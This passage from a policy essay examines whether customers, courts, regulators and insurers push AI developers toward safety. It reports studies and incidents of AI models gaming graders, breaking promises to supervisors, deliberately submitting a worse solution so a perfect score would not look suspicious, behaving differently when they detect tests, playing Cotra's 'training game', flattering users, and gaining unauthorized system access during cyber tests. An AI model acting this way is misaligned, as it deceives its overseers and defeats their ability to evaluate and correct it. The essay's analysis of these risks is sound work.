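By contrast, a company that deceives the people it does business with can suffer a large loss of reputation. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much from damaged reputation as from legal penalties. The airline study fits the same pattern. Investors and passengers can protect themselves by changing how they deal with the company, but someone who lives downstream of a chemical plant usually has no dealings with it and so can't protect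 themselves this way.

Even with a liability shield, a developer that harms its customers can expect to lose sales. But if AI companies are like polluters, a shield that covers harm to strangers removes almost all of the developer's financial cost from that harm. Illinois's SB 3444 would have covered disasters whose victims were mostly strangers, and Bessent's objection to shields is strongest in such cases.

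AI developers might lose more reputation than polluters do, because buyers can learn something about an AI agent from an attack it carries out, while they can't learn anything about a factory's paint from its smoke. OpenAI's third quarter suggests that the extra loss in the July case was not large.

### Failures that buyers cannot see

Customers can't reward safety unless they can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and the way developers train models can make the two harder to tell apart.

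In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores its attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developer wants, or by working out what the grader will score highly. Its behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards the right things, and differs only when the grader makes a mistake or isn't there.

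Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, took an earlier and a later saved version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which the two preferences are reversed. Then they gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

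| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that cared about its developer's wishes would have been more honest when it believed that OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The later version did the opposite and followed the grader. Its good behavior in the third column is real, but it depended on a belief about who was grading it.

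None of these versions had received safety training, and OpenAI didn't sell them, so the percentages are evidence of what this kind of training does if nothing corrects it, not of how any product behaves. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning and models get better at recognizing their situation. They also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model obtained a test's answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

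Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave the same way. Anthropic tried to measure how often this suspicion affects a model's choices, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In one audit, it found such an effect in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not report how the choices changed or by how much. The direction of the change matters because a model that becomes more careful when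 it suspects a test will look safer than it is, while one that plays along with an obviously fake scenario may look more dangerous than it is.

The first error could be large. If a model recognized 96% of tests and always behaved well in those, but misused passwords half the time when it thought nobody was checking, testers would see misuse in 2% of their runs. A customer whose ordinary work looked nothing like a test could see it in 50%.

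No real model is known to be this bad. But a customer who compares published scores couldn't tell such a model from one that misuses passwords 2% of the time everywhere, and would pay the same for both. Zuckerberg's argument that labs compete on alignment depends on customers being able to see alignment. If customers see only test results and a few weeks of good behavior, labs compete on those instead.

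### Cotra's argument about hidden failures

In the 2022 essay *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explained why commercial pressure might fix only the failures people see.

Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model, called Alex, by having people rate its work. The company wants to sell Alex, so it corrects any behavior that would embarrass the company. Whenever its staff catch Alex lying, they give it a low rating, and Alex soon stops telling lies that they can catch.

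Alex could have learned to be honest, or to lie only when it will get away with it. The ratings slightly favor the second, because raters sometimes mistakenly reward a pleasing falsehood or mark down an unwelcome truth. A model that can predict these mistakes can score higher than one that is always honest. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game." More testing of the same kind doesn't show which Alex learned, because it passes either way. The danger comes later, when Alex has enough power that a low rating no longer matters to it.

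On this view, customers' demands are part of the problem. They lead the company to remove the visible faults, and both the company and its customers then trust Alex with more.

The main reply is that practical fixes may also prevent failures nobody has seen, because good and bad habits in models seem to spread from one setting to another. Højmark and colleagues cite research in which training a model to cheat on tests also made it misbehave in unrelated situations. In a similar result of their own, a model that had learned to cheat shifted its behavior toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. If training a model to cheat makes it worse in general, then training it not to cheat, which customers do want, might make it better in general. Some tools that developers build for commercial reasons, such as software that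 monitors agents, could also catch hidden problems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that its current ones are severely misaligned in a way nobody has noticed. It lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The disagreement is about whether training changes what a model is trying to do, in which case a fix in one place should help elsewhere, or mostly changes the model's beliefs about what graders want and where they are looking. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that gives some support to Cotra's side, because safety training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

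The behavior of today's models supports the reply more than one might have expected in 2022, and a good record should reassure people somewhat. But most of that record comes from models that were worse at recognizing tests, so it is least informative about the models Cotra was worried about. Customers can't resolve the question by comparing products. Resolving it requires tests that a model can't distinguish from real work, or tools that read its internal activity, and only the developer and outsiders with unusual access can use those tools.

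### Demand for riskier products

The customers discussed so far were indifferent to a danger or unaware of it. Customers may also want the feature that makes a product dangerous.

Flattery is the best-documented example. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, flattering replies made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

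A developer that looked only at ratings and repeat visits would conclude from this that it should flatter people. OpenAI made roughly that mistake in April 2025. Its customers pushed it in the same direction that August, when it replaced GPT-4o, which many people found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Adam Raine had used GPT-4o, and OpenAI did not remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

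Many of the protesters preferred GPT-4o's writing, and most people who enjoy a friendly chatbot come to no harm. But companies that sell AI companions earn more when users come back often, and the users who come back most may be the ones in trouble. Concern for reputation is a poor safeguard against this harm because the users best placed to complain about the product are attached to it.

When an AI product has weak limits on misuse, customers can get what they want while other people are harmed. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexualized pictures. Grok's developer, xAI, first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made the feature part of what they paid for. About a week later, it blocked such edits of real people. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off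 access to Grok, and British and Californian officials had opened investigations. Government pressure brought about the change, and most of the people it protected had no contract with xAI that they could cancel.

Even customers with no bad intentions can make safeguards unprofitable. Suppose a developer adds a filter to stop people using its agent for fraud. The filter prevents $50 million a year in fraud losses, but it also wrongly blocks one honest task in 200. If customers run 400 million honest tasks a year at $2 each, the developer loses 2 million tasks and $4 million in revenue. The filter saves society far more than it costs the developer, but it only inconveniences honest customers, who would get a better product from a competitor without one.

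Large businesses often want AI models with strict limits and may pay extra for them. A bank, for example, doesn't want its customer service chatbot to flatter people into bad loans or produce obscene pictures, because the bank would get the blame. But these businesses' choices don't protect anyone from customers who choose more permissive models, and someone planning a fraud needs to find only one such model.

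### Racing between developers

Even when customers want more safety, a developer may not have time to provide it. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all affiliated with OpenAI at the time, analyzed this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accepted that market forces, liability and regulation give companies some reason to be careful, but argued that competition to be first can lead every company to invest less in safety than it would like, and less than it would if it could count on the others to do the same.

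In the earlier example of a three-month delay, a developer that waits alone loses $100 million overall, because $200 million of its profit goes to its rival. If both wait, each keeps that profit and gains $100 million overall. The table gives each developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with both releasing immediately.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | Developer +100, rival +100 | Developer −100, rival +200 |
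| Developer releases at once | Developer +200, rival −100 | Both 0 |

The developer earns $100 million more by releasing immediately, whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both release and each ends up $100 million worse off than if both had waited.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identified five changes that make cooperation more likely:

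- Each developer becomes more confident that the other will cooperate. Outside evaluators who can confirm a delay would help with this.
- Both gain more when both cooperate, perhaps because customers will pay more for safety.
- A developer loses less if it cooperates alone, for instance because long contracts keep its customers from leaving.
- A developer gains less by racing while the other cooperates.
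- Both lose more if neither cooperates, as they would if an accident led to harsh rules for the whole industry.

Take the fourth change. Imagine that good engineers refuse to work for the only developer that won't wait, which costs it $150 million. Its gain from racing alone drops from $200 million to $50 million, less than the $100 million it would get by waiting too. Now each developer wants to wait if the other does, and the question is how sure it is. If p is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is the better choice when

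100p − 100(1 − p) > 50p

or when p is more than two-thirds. A developer that is 60% sure of its rival will still race. For this reason, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended correcting false beliefs about how unwilling other companies are to cooperate. An executive who wrongly assumes that everyone else is racing can start a race that nobody wanted.

The table leaves out harm to strangers. If both developers escape the dilemma, they will wait as long as their customers are willing to pay for the delay, and strangers such as Hugging Face's staff will get only the protection that this delay happens to give them.

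The pressure to release quickly has grown since 2019. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years. Developers have to earn that money back, and they need steadily better models to justify the share prices they hope to get when they go public. They also have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run.

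OpenAI, for example, may feel it has little financial room. By Dina's figures, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, for an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic had overtaken it in quarterly revenue earlier in the year and was still well ahead, at about $17 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reports that the two were competing hard for business customers, and that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing and was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

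OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by about $3.3 billion from the second quarter to the third. If new models accounted for half of that increase, delaying them by three months would have cost about $1.65 billion. The company was already losing more than that about every two weeks. Even a sincere executive would find it hard to propose such a delay without knowing that Anthropic would do the same.

Some of these pressures also work in the other direction. A company worth more than a trillion dollars is much less likely to be judgment-proof than the $2 billion developer in the accident model. Meta also delayed Muse voluntarily, which suggests that careful developers can sometimes withstand the disadvantage that racing imposes on them.

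### Which pressure is strongest for each kind of harm

The table below compares customers, courts and regulators for eight kinds of harm under current American law. Regulators include state attorneys general. The last column names the strongest of the three, which may still be weak. In the last two rows especially, regulators come first mainly because customers and courts can do so little. American regulators do not yet have much power over dangerous models.

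| Harm | Customers | Courts | Regulators | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bookings, faulty code or deleted data | Strong, because the buyer notices and pays | Limited by contracts | Rarely involved | Customers |
| Theft of a business customer's data through a hijacked agent | Fairly strong, though many buyers are careless | Limited by contracts | Some data protection rules | Customers |
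| Flattery or dependence that injures the user | Weak, and sometimes in favor of the risk | Growing, through suits by families | Some rules and inquiries, mostly about minors | Courts |
| A customer's misuse of a model against strangers | Weak, and sometimes in favor of the risk | Uncertain, because the developer can blame the user | Able to investigate and demand restrictions | Regulators |
| An agent's damage to a stranger's property | Weak | Fairly strong if the victim can prove carelessness | Mostly disclosure rules | Courts |
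| A stranger's purely financial loss | Weak | Very weak, because of the economic loss rule | Able to seek penalties and court orders | Regulators |
| Hidden misalignment that has not yet hurt anyone | Almost none | Almost none, since there is usually no injury to sue over | Able to require tests, which may miss it | Regulators |
| A disaster that costs more than the developer owns | Weak | Weak, because the developer can't pay | Able to act beforehand, if legislators give them the power | Regulators |

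## How insurers and investors price AI risk

Insurance can let a developer pay a yearly premium instead of bearing the uncertain cost of a future lawsuit. If insurers could measure the risk from AI, they would charge safer developers less long before any accident. So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by restricting what they cover, while investors have kept paying high prices for stakes in developers that warn of catastrophe.

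### How premiums can reward precautions

In the accident model, a developer had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. An insurer covering all of that harm would expect to pay $10 million a year, so it would have to charge at least that much. If the developer bought the $5 million monitoring system, the expected payments would fall to $2 million, and the insurer could cut the premium by $8 million. After paying for the system, the developer would be $3 million better off that year, so it would have a financial reason to buy it even if its executives weren't worried about disasters.

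An insurer can charge careful developers less only if it can check that their monitoring systems are running. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless developers the same, and insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, because an insured developer no longer pays for the harm it causes. Insurers limit this moral hazard by auditing customers, requiring particular precautions, and making customers pay the first part of each loss. If an insurer can't estimate a risk at all, it usually refuses to cover it.

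Risk-based premiums can prevent accidents. Michigan closed a state fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, leaving tank owners to rely on private insurance. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. But an insurer can compare thousands of similar tanks by age and construction, while there are only a handful of frontier AI developers to compare.

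The discount an insurer can offer also depends on the size of the policy. If the insurer pays at most $300 million of the $10 billion, the monitoring system lowers its expected payments by only $240,000 a year, so it could not offer a discount large enough to persuade anyone to spend $5 million. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower.

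### Thousands of claims from one model

Insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million to an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer will pay close to $100 million almost every year. If all the businesses use the same model and one flaw affects them all at once, the average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one.

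The insurer has to keep far more money in reserve to pay claims in the bad year, and the investors who supply that money want a return, assumed in the table to be 8% a year.

| | Unrelated errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed to survive a bad year | About $135 million | $10 billion |
| Approximate yearly premium per business | $10,300 | More than $80,000 |

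Few businesses would pay $80,000 to insure against an average loss of $10,000. In July 2024, insurers saw on a limited scale how one software error can cause losses at many companies. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the crash cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10% to 20%. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company using AI, but not a mistake by one developer that caused 10,000 losses.

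### Exclusions and specialist policies

Most businesses have general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Older policies usually didn't mention AI, so a business could argue that they covered harm caused by it. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional wording that excludes harm arising from generative AI. The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had already asked state regulators for permission to use their own exclusions. Berkley's would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its wording.

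Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November these exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses hadn't checked whether they were still covered. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the exclusions mean. Companies now use AI to write advertisements and screen job applicants, so an insurer could connect it to almost any claim. John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers are instead adding wording that expressly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

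An insurance exclusion for AI could increase the pressure on developers, because a business that has to pay for an AI system's mistakes has more reason to choose a reliable one. But the exclusion only has this effect if businesses know about it, and many don't, according to Erin Kenneally, an insurance specialist interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026).

Specialist policies fit the theory better because the insurer examines the AI system first. In 2025, the startup Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses caused when an AI tool performs worse than it did in Armilla's tests. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, its owner could claim, but a mistake within the expected 5% might not qualify. Another startup, AIUC, sells insurance for AI agents that pass an audit against a standard it helped create. An insurer that audits its own customers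 loses money if it is too lenient, which makes it more trustworthy than an auditor who only collects a fee. But specialist policies generally pay out at most tens of millions of dollars, far too little to cover a disaster.

Frontier developers have trouble getting enough insurance. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company also disclosed that insurance had not fully covered its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

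A developer with little insurance still has reason to be careful if it can pay for the harm it causes. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. It could pay for a $10 billion accident, and would save the full amount by preventing one. But without insurance, it loses an outside inspector with money at stake.

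### Whether missing insurance stops sales

The evidence so far suggests that customers will buy from AI developers that can't get enough insurance. If they refused, insurers' doubts would quickly become a problem for those developers. By October 2025, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were struggling to insure themselves fully. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was still $33.24 billion, up about 1,200% from a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). The general liability exclusions were spreading during the same months. Some cautious customers may have stayed away, but too few to slow the growth noticeably.

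Customers bargain over who pays if something goes wrong, so they can shift part of the risk to the developer and still buy its product. Large businesses commonly require their software suppliers to carry insurance, and they ask for indemnities, which are promises to pay certain claims on the customer's behalf. Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

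The best-known AI indemnities cover copyright. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend certain business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights. The promises generally exclude customers who knowingly infringe or who turn off the developer's filters. They don't cover the damage when an agent deletes the customer's records or breaks into a stranger's computers. Sellers reports that some of Anthropic's indemnities have no cap, which gives the company a strong reason to prevent the harms they cover.

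For other harms, developers rely on contracts that limit what a customer can recover. Anthropic warned that these limits may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made most of these admissions in its Form S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

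Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Nolan reports that the company also warned that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at concealing their objectives.

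The disclosure on insurance said that Anthropic lacked enough coverage, and that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity to cover a catastrophe. This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's faith in liability, because if the whole insurance industry couldn't pay for the harm, the developer probably couldn't either.

Anthropic told investors that the rules it supports could raise its costs and slow its growth relative to competitors. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes these warnings and also notes a complaint that regulators had used Anthropic's disclosures to scrutinize it more closely than less transparent companies. These statements are slight evidence against the accusation that Anthropic wants regulation for profit, since a company can be sued for misleading its investors. But lawyers fill risk disclosures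 with everything that might conceivably go wrong, so a warning that a rule could be costly doesn't show that Anthropic expects it to be.

Anthropic also said it might delay or cancel a model that needed more testing, and that this could harm its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An investor could read this as a promise of caution or as a reason for Anthropic to avoid delays. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also concludes from it that Anthropic won't slow down alone, even though Sacks and Bessent have invited it to.

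Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and suggests that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. The filing focuses on investors because securities law is meant to protect people who buy shares. A company has to disclose harm to other people if that harm could affect the investment, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or new rules.

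### False safety claims and shareholder lawsuits

American securities law requires a company going public to disclose its finances, significant lawsuits and the material factors that make its shares risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over most later statements have to prove intent or recklessness.

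A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018, Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that its risk warnings had not materially changed, although executives already knew that a flaw in Google+ had exposed users' private data. A federal appeals court let the shareholders' suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. The case gave Anthropic a good reason to describe its models' actual break-ins instead of just warning that they might happen.

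The Boeing 737 MAX case is a closer parallel to a false claim about safety. After the first of two fatal crashes, Boeing told the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." The SEC alleged that Boeing knew at the time that the plane's flight control software posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case without admitting the allegation.

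If an AI developer falsely claims that its agents are secure, an investor might buy a share for $100 and see it fall to $80 when the truth comes out. The investor could recover up to $20, but the people whose computers the agents attacked would get nothing from that lawsuit. Securities law, like California's penalties for misleading the public, gives a developer more reason to be honest about safety than to improve it. That honesty still helps customers, journalists and regulators learn about dangers.

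Insurers price this risk too. Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to pay for shareholder suits, and Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this insurance.

### Losses that shareholders don't bear

Shareholders can lose the money they paid for their shares, but under limited liability they don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Anthropic is reportedly seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. Suppose a company worth that much has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but its shareholders expect to lose at most $2 billion, so a share price that accurately reflected their risk would still leave out at least four-fifths of the harm. A precaution that cost $3 billion a year and halved the risk would save society $5 billion a year but save shareholders at most $1 billion.

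Victims couldn't collect the full $2 trillion either. Most of that value is future profit that investors expect, and a company that had just caused a disaster might never earn it. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in June, and it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

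Some investors have reason to care about harm beyond an AI developer's own losses because they own shares in many other companies. In October, Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, urged Anthropic to delay its stock market listing until it had addressed safety concerns. The city's pension funds had only $7 million invested in Anthropic but more than $325 billion in total, according to Insurance Journal's *NYC Comptroller Levine Urges Anthropic to Pause US IPO* (2026). An AI disaster that damaged the wider economy could cost the funds much more than their stake in Anthropic.

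Levine could do little except write a letter, and Anthropic filed for its listing eleven days after the letter became public. Public shareholders will have almost no control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and that the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. This structure also protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to spend less on safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects.

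### Mandatory insurance and industry pools

Governments could require developers to insure against harm that would otherwise fall on victims, as Weil proposes. A legislature could also create an industry pool like the one for nuclear reactors.

Shipping shows that compulsory insurance can work. An international convention has required large oil tankers to carry insurance against spills since the 1970s. Mutual clubs, whose members insure one another and share the largest claims, cover most of the world's shipping fleet. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress required shipowners to provide guarantees that they could pay for pollution in American waters. The clubs refused to issue these guarantees, but new specialist insurers did so before the main deadline in 1994. A refusal by established insurers therefore does not always leave a risk uninsured, although in this case the new insurers knew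 roughly how much they could lose because Congress had limited most owners' liability.

If AI developers insured one another through a mutual club, OpenAI's engineers could judge Anthropic's precautions better than an ordinary insurer or almost any other outsider. They would also want to, because OpenAI would share the cost of Anthropic's claims. But the developers would have to show their rivals how unreleased models work. They could also set unfair premiums for a new competitor, which would raise the same antitrust problems as a private agreement to slow down.

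Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that the government insure against disasters too large for private companies to cover. Developers would have to join and pay a fee based on their risk, which officials would estimate by surveying experts. Like Shavell's tax on expected harm, the fee would charge developers for the risk of disasters that their shareholders can now ignore. But it would be only as accurate as the experts' estimates, which differ enormously.

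In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can judge safety well enough to improve it. They point to cyber insurers, who struggled to find out which precautions worked and did little to make their customers more secure. Kenneally fears that AI insurers will repeat the mistakes cyber insurers made with ransomware. She told Hinton that standard cybersecurity controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells insurers evidence about AI risk, so she has an interest in convincing them that their current methods are inadequate.

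The objection is much weaker for common errors than for disasters. If businesses file thousands of claims over wrong bookings and deleted files, insurers will soon learn which AI agents cause them. An unprecedented catastrophe has no past claims to learn from, so insurers would have to rely on tests and near misses, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

The required amount would therefore matter more than the insurers' skill. A legislature that required $300 million of cover would change little at a company with $131 billion. If it required $1 trillion, probably no insurer would sell the policy, and the requirement would effectively ban frontier development. At some amount in between, insurers would decide which models could go ahead, and the United States would have an approval process run by private companies.
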